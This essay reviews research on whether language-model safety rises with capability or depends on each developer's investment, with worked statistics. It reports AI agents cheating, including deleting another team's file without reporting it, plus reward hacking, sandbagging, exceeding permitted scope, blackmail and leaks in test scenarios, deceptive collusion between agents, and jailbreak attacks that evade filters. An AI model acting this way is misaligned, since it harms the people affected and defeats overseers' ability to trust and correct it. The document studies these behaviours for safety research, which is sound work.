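# Whether the safety of language models converges across developers or depends on each developer's investment

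## The question and what each answer predicts

A large language model is a computer program that a developer trains on a large amount of text until it can write, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Several companies build such models, and the models differ in how safely they behave. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, a day apart. The two are close in general ability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one score, and Astra ranks second with 62 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), while Neon ranks third with 61 (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

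Astra and Neon differ widely on one test of conduct. The security company Gray Swan gives ordinary jobs to agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, and counts the runs in which they cheat. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case of cheating, in which an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

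The question is whether differences like this one shrink or last. They might shrink as models grow more capable or as developers learn from each other's research, but they might last because some developers put more staff, money and computing power into safety than others, and give up more of their models' usefulness for it. If safety comes with capability, customers and regulators can expect the weaker developers to catch up without much pressure, but if it depends on investment, somebody has to watch each developer separately.

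### Where a model's safety properties come from

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. The model picks up most of its knowledge at this stage, including dangerous knowledge, and isn't rewarded for refusing requests. Developers can try to make the model safer during pretraining by leaving certain texts out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has studied more than 30 leading models, has seen early evidence that this can keep a model from learning harmful skills while it still learns harmless ones. But AISI adds in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, that nobody yet knows how precise or effective the method is in practice.

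Next, in safety training, the model produces answers, people or other models score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If refusals of dangerous requests score well, the model learns to refuse them. OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, a method of this kind, trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

Training by score can also teach bad habits. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) explains that scores are only a proxy for what developers want. A program's passing its tests, for example, is a proxy for its working correctly. When an agent finds a shortcut to a high score, training reinforces the shortcut. This is reward hacking, the behaviour that Gray Swan counted.

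Developers add the last layer of safeguards at deployment, when they open the model to users. Separate monitoring models, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, screen the conversation and block harmful output before the user sees it. Developers may also ban malicious users or pay outsiders to report weaknesses.

Safety training and filters fail in different ways, which matters when comparing two developers' scores. Training changes the model itself, so its effects remain wherever the model is run. A filter runs separately on the developer's servers, so the developer can tighten it after a new jailbreak without retraining the model, but it may cover only one subject, such as biological weapons. AISI points out that an attacker and a capable model can converse in a language or code that a weaker filter cannot interpret. Neither layer works well for an open-weight model, because anyone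 who downloads it can switch off the filters and cheaply train away the refusals.

A test of the finished product therefore measures the model's training and its safeguards together, while a test of the bare model measures only the training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and the later GPT-6 Astra never did. Customers used GPT-5.6 Sol with the safeguards on, so the 48% is not an estimate of how often they encountered this behavior.

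Some safety properties are partly skills. A model has to understand a procedure to warn that it is dangerous, and has to understand a user's instructions to stay within them. Other safety properties are dispositions, such as declining to help with a poison or not cheating on a task when cheating would work. It isn't obvious that more capable models have more of these. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models attacked simulated computer systems under fixed rules. In some runs, a model considered in its written reasoning whether a step would count as cheating and then took it anyway, so better understanding would not have helped. AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating, and concluded that training techniques substantially shape the behaviour.

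Many tests measure both skill and disposition, and the choice of metric can determine which of them affects the score more. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety tests, shows this with R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Balanced accuracy, the average of the model's success rates on harmless and unsafe records, rose with performance on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. The correlation stayed between 0.66 and 0.82 (1 would be perfect) whichever organisation's models the audit left out. Specificity, the share of harmless records that the model labels safe, had a correlation with MMLU of only 0.04 to 0.32. A model that labelled every record safe would get full marks on specificity, so this metric partly reflects how readily a model labels records unsafe, which has little to do with knowledge.

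### Three explanations

The capability explanation holds that safety rises with general capability, because a more capable model recognises more tricks and gains more from the same safety training. *Safetywashing* (2024) introduced a simple check. It finds the single axis along which many models' scores on ordinary tests differ most, and uses each model's position on that axis as its capability score. It then calculates the rank correlation between the capability scores and the results of a safety test, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the two rankings of the models agree. A high value suggests that the safety test mostly tracks capability. A value near zero suggests that it measures something else, and a negative value suggests that more capable models do worse on safety.

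How neutral the capability score is depends on what it measures. Artificial Analysis (2026) divides its current index equally among office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. But 5% of the total score is for not making up answers, which many people would call honesty.

AISI states the investment explanation most plainly. It concluded from its attacks on deployed models that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that go into developing, testing and deploying them. A company's choice of which models get its best defences also matters. This conclusion deserves some weight because AISI's testers worked alongside the companies, but it is still a judgement, since AISI doesn't compare the test results with figures for staff or spending in its chapter on safeguards.

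If the shared-research explanation is right, methods, data and findings spread until every developer reaches a common baseline. Some practices have spread. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the model-evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies with published safety policies. The policies METR first compared, in 2024, all used capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger precautions) and committed the companies to test for them. Safety experts from several companies also contributed to a common classification of safety tests, the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. But similar policies don't guarantee similar results. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are both on METR's list, yet their models differ tenfold in how often they cheat.

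A line of algebra helps to keep the explanations apart. Write a model's safety score as

S = B + k × C + D

where C is the model's general capability and k is the slope, the amount of safety that comes with each extra point of capability. B is the baseline that all developers share at the time of release, and D is the developer effect. If capability explains safety, k is large and D is close to zero. If investment does, D is large and follows what each developer puts in. If shared research does, B rises from year to year and D fades.

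| Explanation | Slope of safety on capability | Gap between equally capable models of different developers | That gap over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Positive, within every developer's models and across them | Close to zero | Stays close to zero |
| Investment | Flat among developers that invest alike | Large, in the order of investment | Lasts as long as investment differs |
| Shared research | Positive across years, flat among models of the same date | Small, apart from delays in copying | Shrinks |

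The slope of safety against capability is the weakest of these tests, because safety may well rise with capability across the models of the past few years whichever explanation is true. Newer models are more capable and also benefit from more safety research, and rich developers can afford both large training runs and large safety teams. Release date and developer wealth are therefore confounders. Regression, which compares models while holding such factors equal, can remove part of their influence.

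General capability can hardly explain a tenfold difference between Astra and Neon on this one property when their capability scores are so close. But the difference may not come from investment either, because D includes everything that sets one developer apart from another, such as a batch of training tasks that happened to reward cheating, a different idea of what the product is for, or luck. Crediting investment requires evidence that the developers with the better D invested more.

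A lasting gap doesn't rule out shared research either. If every developer copies the leader's methods a year late and the leader keeps improving, the gap never closes, even though everyone eventually gets all of the research. A better check in that case is whether the other developers' models are now as safe as the leader's were a year ago.

The capability explanation predicts that differences in safety across the industry will shrink over time only if developers' capabilities converge, which may not happen. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis put the top open-weight model 12 points behind the best model overall, up from an earlier gap of 3.

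### What counts as convergence

Convergence can mean that the spread in safety between developers shrinks, or that the laggards improve faster than the leaders. Economists, who ask the same question about rich and poor countries, call the first sigma-convergence and the second beta-convergence.

The spread in scores can grow even when low-scoring developers improve faster than the others. If one developer's score rises from 60 to 62 and another's from 50 to 74, the second has improved far more, but the gap between them has grown from 10 points to 12. Noise can also look like catching up, because a developer whose model scored low by chance will usually score higher next time, even if it has changed nothing. The spread matters more than the rate of improvement to someone choosing between models or worrying about the least safe one.

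The spread between developers depends on which ones are in the sample. It widens when a new company releases a carelessly made first model, even if no other developer gets worse, so a fair comparison tracks the same developers on the same test over time.

Even then, a shrinking spread may not mean that safety is converging. Suppose two developers' models refuse 60% and 80% of dangerous requests in one year, and 97% and 99% in the next. The gap falls from 20 points to 2, but the weaker model goes from failing twice as often as the stronger one to failing three times as often. That difference matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each of 50 attempts has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one succeeds about 39% of the time. With a 3% chance, the figure is 78%.

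This is a ceiling effect. When every model scores near a test's maximum, the scores bunch together even if the models still differ. This happened recently in capability testing, where Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from its index in September because models had saturated it. Safety tests can have the same problem. Measured by the share of runs without cheating, Astra and Neon score 99.2% and 92.0%, which makes them seem similarly well behaved.

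The bottom of a scale also hides differences between developers. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, so all developers would get the same yes-or-no score, even though the time experts needed to find a jailbreak varied a great deal. Harder tests help with both problems, as do measures with no fixed limit, such as hours of expert work or the ratio of failure rates.

### Mixed answers

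The three explanations can all be true at once. Shared research may give every developer a minimum level of safety, while investment determines how far each one exceeds it. A method like Deliberative Alignment needs a model that can reason, so capability and investment each increase the effect of the other. Leading developers' investment also funds some of the research that others copy.

The mixture of convergence and dependence on investment can also differ by safety property. Recognition of hazards could plausibly rise with capability at every developer, while refusal of plainly dangerous requests settles at a common baseline and resistance to determined attackers remains limited to developers that invest in it. Existing tests already give conflicting safety rankings. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compared 18 models on three agent-safety tests and got a different ranking from each. A model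 near the top on AgentHarm, which measures whether agents carry out harmful tasks, could come near the bottom on R-Judge specificity.

Astra is just as uneven. It rarely cheated in Gray Swan's scenarios, but Artificial Analysis found that it guesses 59% of the time when it does not know the answer to a factual question. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) warns users about reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by the same model. He thinks it aims for what an automated grader would score highly, which may not be what the user meant. This is one reviewer's impression, while Gray Swan's figure comes from repeated runs. Both can be right because Gray Swan's 25 scenarios cover only a small part of what people ask an agent to do.

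## Correlations between safety scores and general capability

If capability explains safety, more capable models should do better on safety tests. *Safetywashing* was the first study to check this across many safety tests. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety, which a developer can do whenever a safety test mostly measures capability.

### The method and its results in 2024

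The calculation starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each ordinary test. *Safetywashing* used twelve tests, among them MMLU, school mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and 26 chat models, which developers have trained to answer users. The researchers rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1, so that tests with widely spread scores would not dominate. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weights that make the weighted sum of the columns vary most from model to model. That sum is the capability score:

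capability score = w₁ × z₁ + w₂ × z₂ + … + w₁₂ × z₁₂

where each z is the model's rescaled result on one test and each w is that test's weight. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation across the twelve tests. For 27 base models, which have gone through pretraining only, it captured 78.3%. Models that do well on one ordinary test mostly do well on the others, which is what makes it reasonable to speak of general capability at all.

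Before correlating this score with each safety test, the researchers flipped any test on which a high score is bad. As a yardstick for the results, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.815, and the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. The researchers call anything below 0.40 low. The table gives their results for chat models, with positive numbers where more capable models came out safer. (The paper writes them as percentages, 78.7% for 0.787.)

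| What the test rewards | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people or a judge model prefer | MT-Bench | 0.787 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.621 |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.822 |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.499 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.668 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.812 |
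| Lack of social bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.373 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.285 |
| | Discrim-Eval | 0.332 |
| Well-judged confidence (correlation with MMLU accuracy) | RMS calibration error | 0.201 |
| | Brier score | 0.955 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Human-written | −0.314 |
| | TAP, written by another model | −0.428 |
| | GCG, found by automated search | −0.284 |
| Lacking hazardous knowledge | WMDP, biology | −0.875 |
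| | WMDP, chemistry | −0.811 |
| | WMDP, computer attacks | −0.860 |

Most of the high positive correlations are for tests with right and wrong answers, such as ETHICS and TruthfulQA, where knowledge helps. Knowledge also explains the large negative correlations for WMDP, because ignorance counts as safe on that test. People tend to prefer competent answers, so it isn't surprising that scores on the two preference tests also rise with capability.

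Small changes to a test can reverse its correlation with general capability. BBQ asks questions that invite stereotyped answers. More capable models did somewhat worse on its ambiguous version, where the text doesn't contain the answer. When the text does contain the answer, the task becomes ordinary reading comprehension, and the correlation between capability and score rises to 0.768.

The two calibration measures differ because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Suppose one model is 60% confident in its answers and right 60% of the time, while another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both have a calibration error of zero. But the Brier score, on which lower is better, adds a term equal to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. This term is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, so the second gets a better score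 for honesty about its confidence only because it answers correctly more often.

*Safetywashing* classifies the results for MACHIAVELLI as low, along with those near zero. That makes sense for its purpose, because a developer can't pass off capability as safety on a test where capability doesn't help. But the difference matters for whether safety comes with capability, because a correlation of −0.5 means that the more capable models tended to behave worse.

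With 26 models, any correlation between about −0.39 and 0.39 could be due to chance. Two of the three jailbreak results and all three bias results fall in that range. Rank correlations also measure only how closely two orderings agree, not how much safety improves with a given gain in capability. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and none of them reasons at length before answering, as leading models now do. They range from the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B to Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, and a correlation across such a wide range of ability does little to explain why two of today's best models differ.

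### Resistance to attack

AISI made a similar comparison with newer models, using their scores on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, and their resistance to attack. More capable models tended to resist attack slightly better (r ≈ 0.31). A linear relationship with GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the public competition in March and April 2025 that produced the attacks. Gray Swan and AISI invited people to make agents break their operators' rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models.

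AISI doesn't say how many models its comparison includes, but it is probably 19. With 19 independent models, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.67. That excludes a correlation as strong as the one between capability and TruthfulQA, but not a correlation of zero, or one of 0.6, which would make capability a major influence on resistance. If the true correlation were 0.31, a study of 19 models would have about a 25% chance of detecting it, and an 80% chance would require about 80 models. The real uncertainty is larger, because models from the same developer tend to fall to the same attacks and so aren't independent.

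AISI is right that more capable models don't reliably have stronger safeguards, a conclusion it also bases on how long its experts took to break different systems. But the figure can't show that capability hardly matters. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* calls the trend "non-negligible" but points to individual models that depart from it. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini have comparable capabilities but differ substantially in how often attacks succeed. GPT-4.5 is much larger than GPT-4o and does better on capability tests, but it isn't correspondingly more resistant to attacks. These pairs are better evidence than the coefficient, although they support only the narrower claim that capability doesn't guarantee resistance.

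Results for jailbreaks have changed since 2024, when more capable models resisted them slightly less well. *Safety, or Just Capability?* put 50 forbidden requests to each model inside three published jailbreak templates, and measured capability as the average of MMLU and GPQA scores. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the correlation between capability and resistance was 0.08. In an enlarged sample of 41 models, it was 0.34, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.60, though the difference between the two samples could be due to chance.

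One plausible reason the correlation has changed sign since 2024 is that the templates date from 2023 and developers have had time to train newer models against them. Under one of the templates, a role-play prompt, 11 of 22 models refused every request. Release date would then be a confounder and could produce a positive correlation even if capability had no effect on safety scores.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tests whether capability improves safety by giving a model a better command of the language used in an attack. It covers 100 combinations of ten leading models and ten languages. Accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU correlated at −0.47 with the attack success rate, so attacks tended to work less often where accuracy was higher. Accuracy also correlated at 0.84 with a score for cultural sensitivity.

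The researchers then subtracted each model's average and each language's average, and the two correlations fell to −0.03 and 0.23. So a model that is unusually accurate in a language isn't unusually hard to attack in that language, which counts against the language route. This result doesn't show whether more capable models are harder to attack overall, because subtracting each model's average removes the overall differences between models.

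### Safer plans or only better plans

A safety score can rise with capability even when models become no more careful. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) show how in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, which tests models on planning a robot's actions. One instruction is to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Laying the knife on the table achieves the goal but leaves it within the child's reach, while shutting it in a drawer achieves the goal safely. The model is told that a child is near the table but has to infer that this makes the table dangerous. A program checks each plan against formal rules, so the score doesn't depend on a judge model.

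The test yields three measures:

- Feasibility (F) is the share of tasks on which the plan works.
- Safety (S) is the share of tasks on which the plan works and causes no danger.
- Safety intention (SI) is the share of tasks on which the plan avoids danger, whether or not it would work. To calculate it, the program supplies whatever an action lacks, such as an open drawer, so that the step can run. It then checks whether any step triggered a danger.

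Across 23 models, Zhang and colleagues found that

S ≈ F × SI

with an R² of 0.99. Part of that fit is automatic. By definition, S equals F times the share of working plans that are safe, so the formula adds only that this share is close to SI. It is still useful, because it separates gains in planning from gains in care.

Among 18 open-weight models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each tenfold increase in size raised feasibility by 26.8 percentage points on average, safety by 12.0 and safety intention by 4.5. Safety rose 0.45 times as fast as feasibility (95% interval 0.34 to 0.55), and safety intention rose 0.17 times as fast (0.05 to 0.34).

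The ratio of 0.45 is about what one would see if models became no more careful, so it does not by itself show progress on safety. If models of every size avoided danger in 45% of their plans, every 100 additional working plans would include 45 safe ones, and the safety score would rise 0.45 times as fast as feasibility. Safety intention lay between 38% and 57% for all 18 models.

Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama model had a feasibility of 0.5% and a safety intention of 41.4%, while the 405-billion-parameter model had 52.5% and 52.0%. Multiplying the two rates gives safety scores of about 0.2% and 27%. Had safety intention stayed at 41.4%, the larger model would still have scored about 22%, so roughly four-fifths of the gain comes from better planning. The share of tasks with a working but dangerous plan also rises, from 0.3% to about 25%, because the small model's plans rarely work at all.

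These figures may understate how much more careful larger models are. The program skips actions that don't exist in the task, so a weak model that writes nonsense can get credit for avoiding danger, which would inflate the scores of the smallest models. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 plans by hand and got the same result as the program every time, so the distortion is probably small.

Safety and capability can also diverge within a single model. When irrelevant actions were added to the task descriptions, GPT-5-mini still produced working plans almost every time, but its safety intention fell by 24.4 points.

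The best planners still differ widely in how often their plans are safe. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking both produced working plans for more than 99% of tasks, but 81% of GPT-5's working plans were safe, compared with 57% of DeepSeek's. Gemini 3 Pro was the best planner, failing on 0.4% of tasks, but it produced dangerous plans for more than 28%.

Three proprietary reasoning models, GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini, scored 71% to 81% on safety intention. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which ran without extended reasoning, scored 50% and 55%, in the same range as the open-weight models. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the gap, since the open-weight reasoning models scored below 57%. The developer alone doesn't explain it either, because OpenAI has a model in each group. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training methods do, but developers describe their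 methods too vaguely to check this.

### Conduct as agents and under disagreement

Safety intention is close to what the previous section called a disposition, and other tests of dispositions also show little relation to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models take harmful actions when working as agents. Safety scores on this test had a correlation of about 0.10 with ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and was among the most prone to harmful actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet was much less prone to them than most of the models rated above it.

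*Safety, or Just Capability?* used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did one or the other in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Among the first 21 models, capability had a correlation of −0.44 with good conduct, which would fit the negative correlations for sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI in 2024. But the correlation shrank to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40, and was 0.07 among the 19 added models alone.

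The same study shows how easily small samples mislead. Two agent-safety scores had a correlation of −0.64 across its first seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When the researchers repeatedly picked seven of those 18 at random, a quarter of the samples had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Two studies from 2026 examined how models behave in longer or less scripted exchanges. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) let models run competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year and email one another. The researchers neither instructed the models to deceive or collude nor warned them against it. A judge model classified 2,583 emails, and a program checked factual claims against the simulation's records. The researchers counted 12.6% of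 the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats.

The rate of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models. To measure capability, Li and colleagues ranked twelve of the models by the profit each made when it ran a business without competitors. The rank correlation between capability and the rate of misaligned emails was −0.07, and it was −0.11 and −0.05 when they repeated the classification with two other judge models. Stronger models also did not single out weaker ones. About two-thirds of the misaligned emails contained false claims, but the researchers found explicit intent to mislead in only a minority of cases. Many of the false claims may have been mistakes, which a more capable model might be expected to avoid.

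However, the data are too noisy to rule out a moderate correlation. With twelve models, the 95% interval around −0.07 runs from about −0.6 to 0.5. Some models' rates are very imprecise, since the number of emails per model ranged from 21 to 469. A model's rate also depends partly on its trading partners, because the odds of a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high when the recipient had recently sent one.

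The vending study also doesn't support a developer effect. Average rates were 15% for Anthropic's models, 12% for Google's and 11% for OpenAI's, while the spread between versions from the same developer was 4.6 times the spread between these averages. Averages always vary less than the individual models behind them, but these vary even less than one would expect if developers made no difference. With only three developers, this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that developers account for whatever differences capability doesn't explain.

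The second study, *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), tested what models do when a user disputes an answer. It put 2,310 staged disagreements to each of 14 models and used a judge model to label the 32,340 replies. GPT-5.2 abandoned its original claim in 0.8% of replies, and DeepSeek's old 7-billion-parameter model did so in 40%.

Those two extremes fit the capability explanation, but the models in between don't. Qwen2.5-7B, about the same size as the DeepSeek model, abandoned its claim in only 1.8% of replies. The researchers placed Claude Haiku 4.5 in their most capable group, but it kept its claims far less often than average, much like the small models Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

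Alnasser and colleagues compare groups of seven, two and five models but don't calculate a correlation with capability, so their finding that behaviour doesn't follow capability is descriptive, not the result of a statistical test. Standing firm isn't always right, but about 96% of first answers to factual questions were correct, so a model that abandoned one was usually making a mistake. The result differs from the strong negative correlation for sycophancy in 2024, perhaps because repeating a user's stated opinion is a different failing from giving way after a challenge.

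### Which properties rise with capability

More capable models are better at recognizing moral norms, common errors and hazards. The correlations are near 0.8, strong enough to be clear even in a sample of about 20 models, and the newer models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* show a similar pattern when distinguishing safe from unsafe records of agents' actions. Hazardous knowledge increases with capability just as reliably. A more capable model is better at warning that a mixture is poisonous, but also at explaining how to make it if the model's safeguards fail.

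On present evidence, resistance to attack is at most weakly related to capability. Recent estimates of the correlation across models range from about 0.1 to 0.35, and some of it may come from newer models' additional safety training. The true correlation could be moderate, but even then capability alone would not explain most of the differences between models.

Capability has no stable relation with restraint, which covers choosing the safe plan, not blackmailing anyone, dealing honestly with a trading partner and keeping a correct answer under pressure. Safety intention rises slightly with model size, but the results for blackmail and leaks changed with the sample. AISI also found no clear trend for cheating. The samples are too small to exclude a moderate correlation in either direction, but a relation as strong as the one for moral knowledge would probably have shown up.

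A developer whose models catch up in capability should therefore catch up in recognising hazards without much extra effort. There is much less reason to expect the same of restraint or resistance to attack. A correlation across all models can't show whether investment accounts for these instead, partly because differences between developers can hide a real effect of capability. If the developers with the most capable models did the least safety training, safety could rise with capability among each developer's models and still look unrelated to it across the industry.

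## Separating the developer's contribution from capability

A correlation across all models mixes the effect of capability with other differences between developers. A regression can separate the two by giving each developer its own baseline level of safety, called an intercept, and estimating how safety changes with capability from that baseline.

### An intercept for each developer

Suppose that developers A and B have each released two models, with these scores:

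| Developer | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 85 |
| A | 60 | 87 |
| B | 30 | 55 |
| B | 40 | 57 |

At both developers, a model with 10 more points of capability was only 2 points safer, a slope of 0.2. At that rate, B would gain only 4 points of safety by raising its capability 20 points to match A. A's models are 30 points safer on average, so 26 points would remain at equal capability. Across all four models, capability and safety have a correlation of 0.92, and the best-fitting straight line rises by 1.24 points of safety for each point of capability, which would put B's gain at about 25 points instead of 4.

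The single line is steep because four-fifths of the variation in capability is between the two developers and only one-fifth is within them. Its slope is the average of the slope between the developers' averages (30 ÷ 20 = 1.5) and the slope within each developer (0.2), weighted by those shares, which gives 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.24.

The regression that recovers the 0.2 is

safety = developer's intercept + k × capability + period effect + remainder

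where k is the slope that all developers share, and the difference between two intercepts is the developer effect. The intercepts and the slope have to be estimated together. Someone who first subtracted the single line and then compared the developers on what was left would find a gap of 5.2 points instead of 26, because the steep line had already absorbed most of the difference between A and B.

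The period effect accounts for release date by raising or lowering all models from the same period by the same amount, so it captures progress that developers share. It can be separated from the developer effect only if the developers' releases overlap in time. If both of A's models came out in 2026 and both of B's in 2024, the 26 points could be a developer effect or two years of shared progress, and these four models alone could not be used to distinguish the two.

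*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a regression of this form to explain capability instead of safety. It predicts the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, from training compute, release period and developer. Developers accounted for 14% to 34% of the variation in scores, depending on which models were in the sample. Another 32% to 47% came from differences between individual models that none of the three factors explained, so even for capability, knowing the developer leaves a lot unexplained.

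Mertens and colleagues also converted each score p to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which would help when safety scores are near a ceiling. Refusal rates of 60% and 80% are 0.98 apart in log-odds, and rates of 97% and 99% are 1.12 apart, so the second gap is no smaller than the first.

Using a single intercept per developer treats the gap between any two developers as constant over time. Testing for convergence requires a separate intercept for each developer in each period, to show whether the spread between developers shrinks. Estimating these intercepts requires several models per developer in every period.

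Among real models from one developer, the slope of safety against capability can be as flat as in the example. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) rates 15 models on capability and on avoiding physical and social harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points above Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points below it on avoiding harm. Two newer Gemini models scored about 0.6 points above Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.05 and 0.11 points above it on avoiding harm.

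*Safety, or Just Capability?* calculated correlations within each of the six organisations that had at least four models in its sample. The correlations averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks, but their signs differed between organisations. Using a single k for all developers is therefore a simplification.

### Shares of variance

Researchers often summarise the role of developers with eta squared (η²), the variation between developers' averages divided by the total variation. In the example, the average safety score is 71, and the four models' scores differ from it by 14, 16, −16 and −14 points. The squares of these differences add up to 904. Replacing each score with its developer's average, which is 15 points above or below 71, gives a sum of 900. Eta squared is therefore 900 ÷ 904, or 99.6%.

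Capability alone explains 85% of the same variation. The two shares add up to far more than 100% because A's models are both safer and more capable, and each share includes all of the overlap. The developer adds 15% when it enters the regression after capability, while capability adds only 0.4% when it enters after the developer. Mertens and colleagues use a Shapley decomposition, which averages over the possible orders and here would give the developer 57% and capability 43%. This is a reasonable way to divide the overlap, but it doesn't show which of the two caused it.

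Eta squared also has a bias that matters when there are many developers with few models each. A developer's average always lies close to its own models, and a developer with only one model fits perfectly. If n models were assigned at random to m developers, eta squared would average

(m − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

With one model per developer, it is 100% whatever the scores are.

The best-known figure of this kind comes from *Report #164*, which Failure First, a research project on attacks against AI systems, published on its own website. According to the report, which covers 21 models from 12 developers, the developer explains 65.3% of the variation in jailbreak success and the number of parameters explains 1.1%. The project concludes that safety training matters 57.5 times as much as size.

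How impressive 65.3% is depends on the unit of observation. If every attack attempt were a separate observation, there would be more than 2,000 data points and almost no bias. Failure First doesn't specify the unit, but it must have used one success rate per model. If it had used single attempts, its figures for each developer would give a developer share of only about 4%, because most of the variation would be between successful and failed attempts on the same developer's models.

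With 21 models and 12 developers, chance alone gives an expected share of 11 ÷ 20, or 55%. The usual correction for this is

adjusted share = 1 − (1 − 0.653) × 20 ÷ 9 = 0.23

The standard significance test compares the variation between developers with the variation within them, each divided by its degrees of freedom. It gives F = (0.653 ÷ 11) ÷ (0.347 ÷ 9) = 1.54 on 11 and 9 degrees of freedom, below the 3.1 or so needed for significance at the 5% level. If developer names were assigned at random, the between-developer share of the variation would be 65.3% or more about a quarter of the time.

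Developers may still make a difference. If their true share were 23%, a sample like this one would produce a significant result only about 15% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about seven models from each of the twelve developers.

The ratio of 57.5 has no useful meaning, since by chance alone the developer would explain 55% of the variance and size only 5%. Size seems to have little effect in these data, but the correlation of −0.11 has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.3. Parameter count is also a poor stand-in for capability, because a recent small model can outperform an older large one.

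Failure First also tested developers on partly different sets of prompts. It counts Ollama, a program for running other companies' models, as a developer, and Ollama accounts for about a third of the attempts. Failure First acknowledges the difference in prompts but argues that prompt selection alone is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 65.3%. That argument is much weaker given the expected 55%. Failure First's *The Scale of the Problem* repeats the 65.3% for 24 models but gives Anthropic an average attack success rate of 3.7%, compared with 9.0% in the report.

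*Safety, or Just Capability?* has a better sample for this purpose, with at least three models from each of seven organisations. After adjusting for capability, it reports an effect size for the organisation of 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks. The measure is epsilon squared, but statisticians use that name for two formulas, and only one corrects for chance. If these figures are uncorrected, the corrected ones would be roughly 0.14 to 0.20 and 0.44 to 0.48. The jailbreak effect is substantial either way, and the reported figure stayed between 0.41 and 0.69 when the researchers left out one organisation at a time. That figure may even be too low, because they seem to have subtracted the overall relation with capability first, the shortcut that reduced the gap between A and B to 5.2 points.

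### Partial pooling

Even with a correction for chance, an ordinary regression estimates each intercept from that developer's models alone, so one lucky model can put a small developer at the top. A mixed model treats the developer effects as draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and estimates τ from all the data. It then pulls each developer's estimate towards the average, which is called partial pooling. In the simplest case,

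estimated effect = raw gap from the average × nτ² ÷ (nτ² + σ²)

where n is the number of models from that developer and σ is the standard deviation among models of the same developer. Suppose that τ and σ are both 10 points. A developer whose only model is 12 points safer than average gets an estimated effect of 6 points. If it had four models that were 12 points safer on average, the estimate would be 9.6.

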